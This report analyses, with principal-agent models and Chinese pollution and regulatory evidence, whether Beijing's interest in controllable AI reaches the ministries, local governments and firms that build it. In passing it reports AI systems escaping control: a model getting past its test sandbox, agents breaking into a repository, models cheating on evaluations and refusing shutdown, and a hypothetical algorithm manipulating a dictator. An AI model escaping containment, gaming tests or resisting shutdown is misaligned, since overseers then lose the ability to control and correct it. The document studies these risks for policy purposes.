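# Does a ruler's interest in controllable AI reach the agencies and firms that build it?

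## What a ruler wants from controllable AI, and who builds it for him

Autocratic governments use artificial intelligence to filter speech, watch the population, police cities and run public services. In this report, "regime AI" means the systems that a government uses to govern, watch, censor or coerce, and the general models from which engineers build them. Autocratic rulers have said publicly that AI must remain controllable, and an autocrat may have stronger personal reasons than an elected leader to want this. But ministries, police forces, city governments and private firms build the systems, and they have concerns of their own. How far they share the ruler's interest in control depends at least as much on how these organisations work as on the software.

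Most of the evidence comes from China, because it has the largest state AI sector and the best public record of one. Its national programme for spreading AI, "AI Plus", extends well into the work of governing. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) lists public safety, law enforcement and cyberspace governance among the uses in the State Council's 2025 blueprint.

### The chain of delegation

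The chain begins with the centre, meaning the ruler and the national leadership and ministries that act in his name. The ruler's reward is staying in power. Ministers draft plans and rules for him, and they rise by showing him results in the fields he assigns them. Security services run much of the surveillance and gain budget and influence by finding threats. Local governments buy and operate many of the systems. In China, their leaders win promotion by meeting targets under cadre evaluation, the Party's system for scoring officials. Contractors such as SenseTime and iFlytek sell finished systems to state bodies and are paid when the customer accepts delivery. Model developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba train the general models that these systems use, and they depend on users, investors and the goodwill of regulators.

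Nobody below the ruler earns a living mainly by keeping AI under control. Some will do it anyway, out of prudence or because a rule requires it, but it takes time away from the work they are mainly paid to do.

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal delegates a task to an agent, who has interests of his own and knows things about the work that the principal does not. A homeowner who hires a roofer, for example, can inspect the finished tiles but not the membrane beneath them. If the fee is fixed, the roofer has a reason to skimp on the membrane, and the homeowner won't find out until the roof leaks. This is called moral hazard, where an agent can act against the principal's interest because the principal cannot fully observe what he does.

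Much of what makes an AI system controllable is hard for its buyer to check. A police chief can see whether a face-recognition system finds wanted men, but he cannot easily see whether the vendor tested it against manipulation, who holds the administrator passwords, or whether the shutdown procedure works. The chief also answers to someone above him, so a ruler who wants careful work has to get it through a chain of delegation in which each person sees only part of the work. Economists have formal models of how much effort is lost in such chains. An AI system that acts with little supervision adds another link whose conduct nobody fully observes.

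### Four kinds of control

"Controllable" has at least four meanings in this field, and people who use the word often do not say which they intend.

- Human control: the system stays within its instructions, and people can stop or correct it.
- Output control: the system says nothing the regime forbids, such as an account of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.
- Access control: only authorised people can use, alter or copy the system and its data.
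- Supply control: the system does not depend on foreign chips, software or firms.

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, shows that a ruler can have one of these kinds of control without the others. A Chinese agency that adopts K3 depends on no foreign developer, so it has supply control over the software, though not necessarily over the chips. But human control lapsed in August 2026, when the model got past the sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, in which the British AI Security Institute was examining it, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Moonshot also gave up most of its access control by releasing K3 with open weights, which means anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters. Once weights are public, neither the developer nor Beijing decides who runs the model or for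 what. For example, according to the same report, the American model repository Hugging Face used an open-weight model from Z.ai to investigate a break-in by escaped OpenAI agents.

Evidence about one kind of control is therefore poor evidence about another. A firm whose chatbot refuses every forbidden topic has not shown that its software agents will stop when told to. This matters a good deal for China, which has a much longer record on censorship, surveillance and data security than on human control of AI.

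Official language blurs the distinction further. The stock phrase is *anquan kekong*, usually translated as "secure and controllable", but *anquan* means both "safe" and "secure". In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, used a longer version, promising AI that is *anquan, kekao, kekong* (safe or secure, reliable, and controllable) (Xi 2026, Chinese text). The official English text has "safe, secure and controllable" and omits "reliable" (Xi 2026, English text).

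Party writers give the phrase still more meanings. Zhang (2026) set out what it requires in a People's Daily essay, *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speed up the building of a secure and controllable AI development system"). Zhang heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, so he explains policy rather than making it. Under the phrase he includes human fallback for high-risk systems, which belongs to human control; tools to recognise and trace content, which can serve output control; and the grading of data and rules on sending it abroad, which belong to access control. The phrase can also refer to supply control. In 2014 China's banking regulator used "secure and controllable" in guidelines that pushed banks towards domestic hardware and software.

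Such breadth is useful both to a leadership that wants all four and to its subordinates. An official can give the same report, that his new system is secure and controllable, whether he bought Chinese servers, installed a keyword filter, or tested the off switch.

### Why an autocrat might care more than others

An autocrat has more to fear than an elected leader from any instrument that could work against him, because he may lose his fortune, his freedom or his life if he is deposed, whereas an elected leader who loses office usually returns to private life. The generals, guards and ministers an autocrat relies on are often the people best placed to depose him, and they also control much of the information he receives.

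The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that an algorithm might only have to learn to manipulate one suspicious man to take over a dictatorship, whereas in a democracy it would have to get around a legislature, courts, regional governments and a press. His example is the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, decide what news reached him. Harari then imagines a security algorithm that warns a dictator that his defence minister is planning a coup. If the dictator believes the warning and removes the minister, the algorithm has in effect picked his government. If he ignores the warning and it was true, he may be killed.

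An algorithm could mislead the ruler in this way because it has gone wrong on its own, which would be a failure of human control, or because an aide, like a modern Sejanus, has tampered with its settings, which would be a failure of access control. The two would look much alike to the ruler, and if he knows the history of palace coups, he will probably suspect an aide before he suspects the machine.

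Harari described what a prudent dictator ought to fear, but he did not show that any particular dictator fears it. His story also leaves out some of a ruler's defences. A ruler can keep several security services with separate systems and compare their reports, as autocrats have long done with human informers. A more awkward difficulty for the argument is that fear of subordinates is also a reason to adopt AI, since a surveillance system can replace officers and informers who might defect. A ruler who distrusts his guards may want the system quickly and tolerate many faults in it. The argument makes an interest in control plausible, but only what rulers say and do can show whether that interest outweighs the attractions of the technology.

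### What China's leaders said in 2026

At the "Summer Davos" meeting in Dalian on 24 June 2026, Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking leader, spoke of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology" and warned of serious consequences if governance failed to keep pace, as AFP reported in *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* (2026). According to the Chinese text of the speech (Li, 2026), he also celebrated "explosive" growth in AI. He said that by the end of May Chinese models were handling hundreds of trillions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) a day, and he promised to speed up the large-scale use of new technology.

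Xi's speech followed on 17 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He had never attended the conference before, though China has hosted it since 2018 (ul Khaliq, 2026). Xi called AI a "trusted tool" and asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI is "always under human control". Near the end he said that governments must keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control". Unlike "secure and controllable", these phrases are hard to read as anything except human control. They also match the safety frameworks of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and AI services. Since 2024, those frameworks have described AI escaping human control.

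Xi was as enthusiastic about growth as Li. He valued the core industries of the "smart economy" at a trillion yuan or more, urged countries to encourage open source, and compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with both speed and stability. Open source is hard to reconcile with access control, and he did not say how to do it. He also did not name any capability that China would give up for control.

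Both men were addressing foreigners, so their words are weaker evidence. Xi was launching an international AI organisation based in Shanghai, and in the passage on human control he also objected to "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar complaint about American export controls. It is easy to call for governance on such an occasion. But a Chinese leader's speeches also serve as instructions at home. Zhang quoted Xi's sentences on human control and treated them as the basis for policy, and officials who want promotion will do the same.

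A domestic statement came on 13 September, when Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, published an article in *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's journal. Chen summarized Xi's views on AI under eight headings, including the formula, in Cowhig's translation, that innovation is the driving force and security the baseline. He then listed six risks, which JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reproduced. The last column of the table sorts them by the kind of control they mainly concern.

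| Chen's risk, in his order | What he described | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict | Output control, extended to content from anyone's AI |
| Cyber attack and defence | New American models speed up the search for software flaws and the writing of malware | Access control over Chinese infrastructure |
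| Espionage and leaks | Foreign agencies harvest data; Chinese users put sensitive material into foreign AI products; outsiders can take over devices through the "lobster" agent tool | Access control |
| Technological imbalance | Foreign states use entity lists, export controls and closed ecosystems to hold others back | Supply control |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, and automated decisions for which responsibility is unclear | Human control, in part |
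| Warfare | AI moves from a supporting part on the battlefield to a key one | None directly |

Loss of human control is not among the six headings. The closest concern is automated decisions, where Chen worried about who bears responsibility and whether the law can keep up. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) described his outlook as one of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

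Chen's remedies have the same emphasis. He put the Party's overall leadership first, with the Party managing both the internet and data, according to UDN's *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」*. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that he also asked for a supervision platform to monitor risks, research on chips and software, and specific laws on developing and using AI. A monitoring platform or a law could help humans control AI, among other purposes, but he did not single out that purpose in the list.

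Chen runs an intelligence service that deals with spies, rumours and leaks, so his article can't be taken as Xi's own ranking of dangers. Xi had spoken in July of keeping AI under human control. Two months later, Chen respectfully restated Xi's views, then gave most of his own list of dangers to threats that his ministry exists to fight. One article cannot establish a pattern, but this is what we would expect to see if the content of a ruler's interest changes when it passes from him to his ministers.

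### The refusal to slow down

A ruler who cared greatly about human control might accept slower AI development to keep it. Beijing seemed unwilling to do so the day after Chen's article appeared. Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, had just published an essay in favour of slowing frontier AI. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of the technology. Senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not asked for a slower pace either, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting.

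The refusal is weaker evidence than it looks, because no Chinese government would have welcomed Amodei's essay as a whole, however much it worried about runaway systems. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and he wanted continued limits on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). In the same article, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety could look like while Washington restricts China's access to computing power. Even the Global Times, a state newspaper that attacked the essay as a Cold War document, argued that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI. President Trump, an elected leader, dismissed the calls to slow down that same weekend. Autocrats are therefore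 not alone in refusing to slow down, which also counts a little against the idea that they care more about controllable AI.

The episode does suggest that the centre will not give up control over supply in exchange for human control over AI, at least on terms written in America. This preference predates the quarrel. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for self-reliance and for development that puts applications first, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). Officials and firms also heard that call, and they can show progress on it more easily than they can show a well-tested off switch.

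The two most senior men in the Chinese government have both expressed an interest in human control of AI. How strong that interest is remains uncertain, since neither said in his speech what he would give up for it, and the one offer that might have tested it was tied to chip controls. Even stronger speeches would not show whether the interest reaches the agencies and firms that build AI. Zhang asked for responsibility for secure and controllable AI to be assigned to specific posts and specific stages of the work. The people in those posts have targets, budgets and delivery dates to meet, and how much attention they give the off switch depends on what they are rewarded for.

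## Why delegation weakens the interest in control

An official may neglect the off switch because he gets little for looking after it, or because he gets a great deal for something else, even if the reward for looking after the switch hasn't changed. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how these effects combine when one person has several tasks and his superior can measure some of them better than others. Earlier models of moral hazard mostly dealt with how to make an agent work hard enough at a single task. When he has several, a reward for one also draws his attention away from the others.

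Their opening example is the proposal to pay schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which standardized tests do not measure. A police chief with a new face-recognition system faces a similar choice if his superiors judge him mainly by how many suspects it finds.

### Two tasks and one agent

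Suppose the agent divides his effort between visible performance, written *a*, and controllability, written *k*. Visible performance is the work his superior can see, such as launching a service or finding wanted men. Controllability is the work of keeping the system under control, such as testing the shutdown procedure or checking who holds the passwords. Both cost him time and trouble. A simple version of the model puts his total cost at

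a²/2 + k²/2 + gak

The squares mean that each extra unit of effort on a task is more burdensome than the one before. The number g measures how much work on one task makes the other harder. If g is zero, the tasks don't affect each other. If g is positive, every hour on the launch makes an hour of testing more burdensome, perhaps because the same engineers do both and the deadline is near. If g is negative, work on one task makes the other easier. The cost function is well behaved only if g lies between −1 and 1.

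The agent earns w_a for each unit of performance and w_k for each unit of controllability. These rewards need not be money. They can be better odds of promotion, a larger budget or a quieter life. He keeps adding effort to a task until the next unit costs him as much as it earns. The next unit of controllability costs him k for the work itself, plus ga for the interference from his other task. The next unit of performance costs a + gk by the same reasoning. He therefore stops where

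w_k = k + ga and w_a = a + gk

The second equation can be rewritten as a = w_a − gk. Putting that into the first equation and gathering the terms in k gives his choice of controllability, and the same steps give his choice of performance:

k = (w_k − g·w_a)/(1 − g²)

a = (w_a − g·w_k)/(1 − g²)

When g is positive, raising the reward for performance, w_a, lowers the value the formula gives for k. If the formula for a task gives a negative number, the agent puts no effort into that task. A ruler can therefore lose control by rewarding performance more.

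### A worked example

Suppose g is 0.5 and a ruler values each unit of performance at 10 and each unit of controllability at 12. If he did the work himself, he would choose k = (12 − 5)/0.75 = 9.33 for controllability and a = (10 − 6)/0.75 = 5.33 for performance.

The ruler hands the work to the head of an agency, who earns the full 10 for performance but only 8 for controllability. The agency head chooses controllability effort k = (8 − 5)/0.75 = 4 and performance effort a = (10 − 4)/0.75 = 8. If the ruler did the work himself, he would choose a controllability effort of 9.33. The agency head's pass-through is his own controllability effort as a share of that, 4/9.33, or 43%.

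The agent's reward for controllability is 8, only a third below the ruler's valuation of 12, yet his effort is less than half of what the ruler wanted. This is because interference from the other task subtracts 5 from both figures, leaving the ruler with a net incentive of 7 and the agent with 3.

If the ruler starts a campaign to spread AI and raises the reward for performance from 10 to 16, the agent's controllability falls to (8 − 8)/0.75 = 0 and his performance doubles to 16. The reward for control has not changed, and the agent has nothing against control, but his time is now better spent on performance. This matters for Chinese policy because Xi and Li asked for control in the same speeches in which they celebrated rapid growth. If local officials hear the demand for growth more clearly, such a speech could lead them to do less about control than before.

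The ruler could also raise controllability by rewarding performance less. Cutting the performance reward from 10 to 6 raises controllability from 4 to 6.67, but lowers performance from 8 to 2.67. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this trade-off to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage. In their extreme case, a homeowner hires a builder whose courtesy and attention to detail matter greatly but cannot be written into a contract. The homeowner then does best to pay no bonus, even for finishing on time, which is easy to measure. A ruler who counts on AI for economic growth would lose performance he needs if he cut the reward this way.

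### Why control earns less than it is worth

The example assumed that the agent earns 8 for something worth 12 to the ruler. Such a gap can arise even when the ruler acts sensibly, because good work on controllability is hard to see.

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) wrote that BP had encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive, and that this was probably one of the causes of the company's spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Successful exploration is easy to measure. Inspectors can monitor safety too, but they have trouble telling how strictly crews follow the rules. People under pressure accept a slight delay in repairing a backup system or testing a shutdown procedure because it seems to carry little risk.

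Judgment is even harder because serious failures are rare. Suppose a careless agency has a bad AI accident in two years out of a hundred and a careful agency in one. Both have clean records in nearly every year, so a superior who sees a clean record learns almost nothing about which kind of agency he has. Even an accident only doubles the odds that he is dealing with the careless one. Under Holmström's "informativeness principle", a further measure is worth using in a contract only if it adds information about what the agent did, and a year without accidents adds very little.

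An agent whose career hangs on such evidence faces a gamble, since he may do careful work and still take the blame for bad luck. If he dislikes risk, his superior has to compensate him for it, with higher pay or a safer post, and this limits how much reward the superior will attach to the judgment. For a single task, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives the best rate of reward as

b = B/(1 + rcσ²)

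Here b is what the agent earns for each unit of measured work, and B is what one more unit is worth to the principal. The agent's aversion to risk is r, and c is how steeply the burden of effort rises with each extra unit. The variance of the measurement error, which comes from luck and misjudgment, is σ². With perfect measurement, σ² is zero and the agent earns the full value of his work. As σ² grows, the best b falls towards zero.

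The numbers in the example fit this formula. In the cost function above, c equals 1, so if rσ² is 0.5, work worth 12 to the ruler should earn 12/1.5 = 8. If the error variance were four times as large, the same work should earn only 4. An agent who earned 10 for performance would then do nothing about controllability.

A ruler who understood this would also reduce the reward for performance. If he can measure performance perfectly, Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula gives a best reward of 8 for each task in the example. The agent then puts 5.33 into each, for a pass-through of 57%. So even with well-designed rewards, the ruler would lose more than two-fifths of the effort he wanted.

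Few officials work on commission, but Holmström argued that people who work for promotion face much the same problem, because some of their achievements are more visible than others. In *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, de Janvry, He and colleagues (2023) tested this on 3,785 junior civil servants in 788 Chinese townships. Each had two supervisors, and the researchers randomly chose one to write the evaluation that would affect the employee's chance of a permanent job. They told some employees which supervisor they had chosen, but didn't tell the others until the end of the year.

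Employees who knew which of their two supervisors would evaluate them put more effort into the tasks that supervisor had assigned and improved most in the areas he valued. He also rated them more highly than the other supervisor did. When the evaluator's identity was kept secret, the gap in ratings disappeared and employees did better work overall. The employees in the experiment were clerks, teachers and nurses, so it has no bearing on any of the four kinds of control over AI, but it is good evidence that employees in Chinese offices direct their effort towards what their evaluator can see and wants.

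### What officials did about pollution

The closest large body of evidence on Chinese local leaders concerns pollution. Reducing pollution resembles making AI controllable in that the central government wants it done, but it can slow the growth for which local officials also compete, and the government measures only part of the result. Kevin O'Brien and Li Lianjiang distinguished "hard" targets, which are binding and measurable, from "soft" ones, which are neither. Local leaders consistently put the hard ones first, according to The Diplomat's *Changing Cadre Incentives* (2024).

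Local officials can still pursue a costly goal if the central government measures and rewards their progress. In late 2005, China's central government made cuts in sulphur dioxide the main criterion for evaluating city mayors and Party secretaries. *Career concerns and multitasking local bureaucrats* (Chen, Li and Lu, 2018) compared changes across cities and found that the new criterion significantly reduced emissions.

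But officials may respond more to the measurement than to the goal behind it. Regulators who wanted a cleaner Yangtze focused on chemical oxygen demand, a single indicator of water pollution. According to Chen, Kahn and colleagues in *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China*, that left local officials with little reason to cut more harmful pollutants.

A river monitoring station in China picks up only the pollution that enters upstream of it, and its readings count in officials' evaluations. In *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, He, Wang and Zhang compared factories just above the stations with factories just below. Those above emitted 57% less pollution and were 24% less productive, according to *Productivity in Polluting Industries*, a summary by EPIC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. The productivity gap opened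 only in 2003, when the central government announced new targets. Officials had cleaned the water that passed the stations, but the stricter regulation reached only a few kilometres upstream.

A pass mark causes a different distortion, because officials have less reason to keep trying once they are sure of meeting it. In *Hybrid Contracts, Multitasking, and Incentives*, Cao, Weng and colleagues (2023) studied daily air quality in Chinese cities whose leaders had to meet a minimum air standard while competing on economic growth. Once a city was sure of meeting its target for the year, its air got significantly worse. Similarly, a rule that every government AI system must pass a safety test could lead officials to pay attention to safety until the system passes and very little afterwards.

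Pollution is easier to measure than the controllability of an AI system, since a chemical reading means about the same thing everywhere. If officials can get good readings at a river monitor while the rest of the river stays dirty, they can probably also pass a checklist about off switches while the AI system stays hard to control. This is an inference, because none of these researchers studied AI.

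### Losses along the chain

A ruler's wishes usually pass through several organizations. If a ministry acts on 70% of what the ruler wants, a city government on 70% of what the ministry wants, and a contractor on 70% of what the city wants, the contractor delivers 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, of what the ruler wanted. If the pass-through at each link were 43%, as in the worked example, the contractor would deliver only about 8%.

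The economist Oliver Williamson built this arithmetic into a model of the firm in 1967. He used α for the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate satisfies, so the lowest level of an organisation with n levels satisfies a fraction αⁿ⁻¹ of the intentions at the top. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) retells his argument at length. Williamson thought some loss would occur even among perfectly loyal people, because messages change as they pass from one person to the next. He cited experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, starting from a picture of an owl and ending with a recognizable cat. The loss would be greater if subordinates also had aims of their own.

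The multiplication assumes that no one further down the chain makes up for earlier losses. This is reasonable for information, since a worker can hardly restore an instruction that never reached him. It is less reasonable for effort, because an engineer may care more about a safe shutdown than the official who hired him does. In that case, the engineer shares part of the ruler's interest even though no one passed it down to him. The 34% figure illustrates how quickly losses can mount and is not an estimate for China.

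Economists have also disputed whether long chains of delegation must weaken control. Calvo and Wellisz argued in 1978 that the outcome depends on how superiors supervise. They found that loss of control does not limit the size of a hierarchy if employees cannot tell when they are being watched. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this result and cite a mathematical refutation from 1981. Whoever is right about firms, an official who knows the date of an inspection has an advantage over one who doesn't.

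The losses also depend on what the superior tries to pass down. *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy*, a study of 215 departments based on 2,363 questionnaires, compared managers' control over people's behaviour with their control over measured results. Control over results passed through three levels of hierarchy with relatively little loss, but control over behaviour showed almost no consistency from one level to the next, apparently because it depended on local conditions. A related study, *Organizational Control*, found that managers turn to measured results when they need legitimate evidence of performance. A manager can report a number to superiors more easily than an impression that his engineers are careful people.

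### When delegation costs less

A ruler can sometimes skip links in the chain of delegation. If a national regulator's staff can directly examine a contractor's system and punish the contractor, they do not need to rely on what the city government passed down. In the arithmetic above, a single link at 70% replaces three. This works only if the staff can recognise a fault and tell who caused it.

An autocrat can also punish more harshly than an employer can, and harsh punishment can make up for poor information about an agent's effort. James Mirrlees proved this in the 1970s for a principal who pays a fixed wage unless results fall below a very low cut-off, and then punishes the agent severely. By lowering the cut-off and raising the punishment together, the principal can get as close as he likes to the effort he would get with perfect information. The scheme works because, when luck follows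 a bell curve, an extremely bad result is overwhelming evidence of slacking, so a diligent agent runs almost no risk of punishment.

China uses a similar scheme for unrest, in which the central government blocks the promotion of local leaders who fail to keep protests below a threshold (Yang 2024, *China*). The idea is less promising for AI accidents. Holmström called Mirrlees's example "extremely unrealistic" and showed that such a scheme performs poorly when the agent can see how things are going before deciding how hard to work. An AI system may also fail badly even when its operator is careful, so a disaster may not be overwhelming evidence of neglect. Severe punishment also gives officials a strong reason to hide faults.

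The argument weakens most when g is below zero, meaning that control helps performance. For example, an agency that logs every change to its face-recognition system can repair it faster. The table repeats the worked example with other values of g. The agent always earns 8 for controllability, and each percentage compares his effort with the effort the ruler would choose himself at that value of g.

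| How the tasks affect each other | Pass-through when performance earns 10 | Pass-through when performance earns 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Each makes the other harder (g = 0.5) | 43% | 0% |
| No effect (g = 0) | 67% | 67% |
| Each makes the other easier (g = −0.5) | 76% | 94% |

In the bottom row, the campaign that eliminated controllability in the original example brings the agent close to what the ruler wanted. Much therefore depends on the sign of g, which may differ between precautions. A software agent that follows its instructions is more useful to a police force than one that doesn't, so some work on human control should benefit the force enough to justify the effort. An official whose superiors are waiting for a launch does not have the same incentive to spend weeks testing beforehand.

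### Which kinds of control should reach the bottom

Yang argues that Beijing can safely delegate wide powers to local governments as long as it can define and directly measure what it wants from them, which has mainly been economic growth. He adds in a footnote that each new criterion creates a multitasking problem and makes it harder to infer effort from results. Applied to AI, this reasoning suggests that the harder a kind of control is for a superior to check, the more delegation should weaken it. Human control is the hardest to check, so it should weaken the most.

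| Kind of control | How a superior can check it | What he can easily miss | Expected pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output control | Ask a forbidden question and read the answer | Odd phrasings that get past the filter | Highest |
| Supply control | Count the domestic chips and read the contracts | Foreign code or parts deeper in the system | High |
| Access control | Inspect permissions and data storage | A copy that someone made without leaving a trace | Middling |
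| Human control | Watch a shutdown drill | What the system does outside the drill | Lowest |

Output control should work well when delegated, because almost anyone, including a minister, can test a chatbot and photograph a bad answer. Failures of human control may leave no such record until something serious happens. A specialist institute was examining Kimi K3 when it got past its sandbox in August 2026. A city police bureau is unlikely to run such tests on the systems it buys.

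The rows differ in more than ease of checking. Supply control may be easy to check but still meet resistance if domestic chips are slower than foreign ones, because g is then high and the agent loses a lot of performance by complying. An official might buy the required servers, show them to the inspectors and run his important work elsewhere. If supply control turns out weaker than the table suggests, this loss of performance could be the reason.

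The prediction is also hard to test. If police bureaus do little about human control, delegation may have weakened the ruler's interest, or he may never have cared much about it. Pass-through compares the agent's effort with what the ruler would have done himself, which nobody can observe directly. The best evidence would come from cases where the centre's wishes stayed the same but its ability to check compliance changed. The next best would come from cases like sulphur dioxide, where the centre tied promotions to a goal and researchers could compare what the same offices did before and after. It would count against the prediction if agencies and firms put as much effort into human control as into censorship when nobody was checking either.

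### What the model leaves out

The agent in the model cares only about his rewards and how much effort he spends, while real engineers and officials often take pride in sound work. Holmstrom and Milgrom allowed for some of this by assuming that people enjoy working up to a point and need incentives only beyond it. If pride led the agent in the example to value each unit of controllability at 4, on top of the 8 he earns for it, he would choose exactly what the ruler wanted. But if the reward for performance then rose to 16, his effort on controllability would still fall by more than two-fifths, from 9.33 to 5.33.

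Background and conviction also affect how officials respond to the same incentives. Persson and Zhuravskaya (2015), in *The Limits of Career Concerns in Federalism*, compared Chinese provincial Party secretaries who had risen within the province they governed to those who had made their careers elsewhere. Both groups had strong reasons to seek promotion, but the local secretaries spent a larger share of their budgets on education and health care and less on construction. Similarly, a loyal Party member might take Xi's words about human control seriously even without a target to meet, though the same loyalty could lead him to spread AI faster.

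The agent may also fear that an accident would harm him personally. A mayor whose traffic system fails could lose his post, and an engineer could go to prison. This fear gives the agent some reason to want the control that the ruler wants, but it covers only the harm he expects to suffer himself. A mayor may have moved to another city before the fault appears. The head of a security service may have little to fear from a system that obeys him instead of the ruler.

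## How the centre turns its wishes into rules

A ruler's statement that AI must stay under human control affects budgets and promotions only once someone in the centre turns it into a duty, with consequences for ignoring it. In the model above, the duty has to raise w_k, the agent's reward for controllability. Whether a Chinese rule does so depends on whether it is binding, who checks compliance and what the penalty is for a breach.

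A leader's wish for control usually passes through several documents before it reaches a firm. After a leader's speech, experts working under a ministry publish a framework that lists risks and suggests remedies. A standards committee turns parts of the framework into technical standards, and a ministry may then issue binding rules, often called "measures", that rely on them. Finally, a firm files papers with a regulator and takes a test. The prefix of a Chinese national standard shows whether it is mandatory (GB), recommended (GB/T) or guidance (GB/Z). A regulator can still make a recommended standard compulsory in practice by asking firms to prove in their filings that they meet it.

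### Output control became a condition of entry

The CAC built its AI rules on the powers it already had over online content. Its provisions on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and created the algorithm registry. A service that can sway public opinion or mobilise people must file a description of its algorithm and a self-assessment of its safety within ten working days of starting. Regulators can warn a provider that fails to file. If it still refuses, they can suspend its updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The suspension would hurt a large platform far more than the fine. The provisions also protect workers and consumers, for instance by letting users switch off personalised recommendations. However, services have to file because of their influence over opinion, so the registry mainly serves output control.

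The CAC and six other bodies went further with the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023. Public services with the same influence over opinion must now undergo a security assessment as well as file their algorithms. In practice the filing works as a licence, because a developer can't open a chatbot to the Chinese public until the regulator accepts it. Provincial offices of the CAC receive the application and test the model with their own questions before the file goes to Beijing. A provider that breaks the measures risks suspension of its service and penalties under older laws on cybersecurity and data.

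TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, set the test in a February 2024 technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. The document later became a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The numbers below come from the 2024 document.

| What the developer tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
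| Training data, screened by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Harmless questions | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The developer draws its test questions from a bank of at least 2,000, which must cover 31 listed risks. The list starts with violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to subvert state power, then covers discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, harm to individuals' rights and unreliable answers in specialised fields. The limit on refusing harmless questions stops a developer from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. If a firm does its own assessment, three responsible people, including the firm's legal representative, must sign the report.

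A model can give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass. That error rate is tolerable for censorship, because one bad answer rarely does much damage and the developer can block the topic the next day. A pass mark of 90% would make little sense for human control, because a single escape from a sandbox may be enough for people to lose control of the model.

The drafters addressed human control in one sentence of the 2024 document, telling providers to watch for long-term risks and to be cautious with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. They attached no questions, sample or pass mark to that advice.

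The measures also leave out a large part of regime AI. They apply to services offered to the public in China, so they don't cover a system that a police bureau runs only for its own officers, or a model that a firm develops but has not yet released to the public.

### Loss of control entered through guidance

TC260 published the first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, under the CAC's guidance. According to The Straits Times, the framework said that future AI might obtain outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, describes the text as non-binding guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* likens it to a toolbox.

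The second edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, kept the structure of the first but sorted risks more finely and introduced principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. It also added the possibility of a sudden leap in machine intelligence and a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website later said that this principle concerned threats to human survival. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the framework a standards roadmap and finds growing concern in it about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

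TC260 released the third edition on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Research institutes, companies and bodies attached to the CAC helped draft it. According to a fuller account in a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, the framework discusses models that cheated on evaluations and refused shutdown commands. It also proposes that each software agent have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, that a person approve high-risk operations, and that operators revoke an agent's credentials and clear away leftover processes when they retire it. These proposals are concrete enough for an engineer to follow, and most of them concern human control.

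But the same edition also covers ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and foreign export controls. It classes export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI because they can cut off supplies. All four kinds of control therefore appear in one text, and a firm that wants to show it is following the framework can start with whichever part is cheapest.

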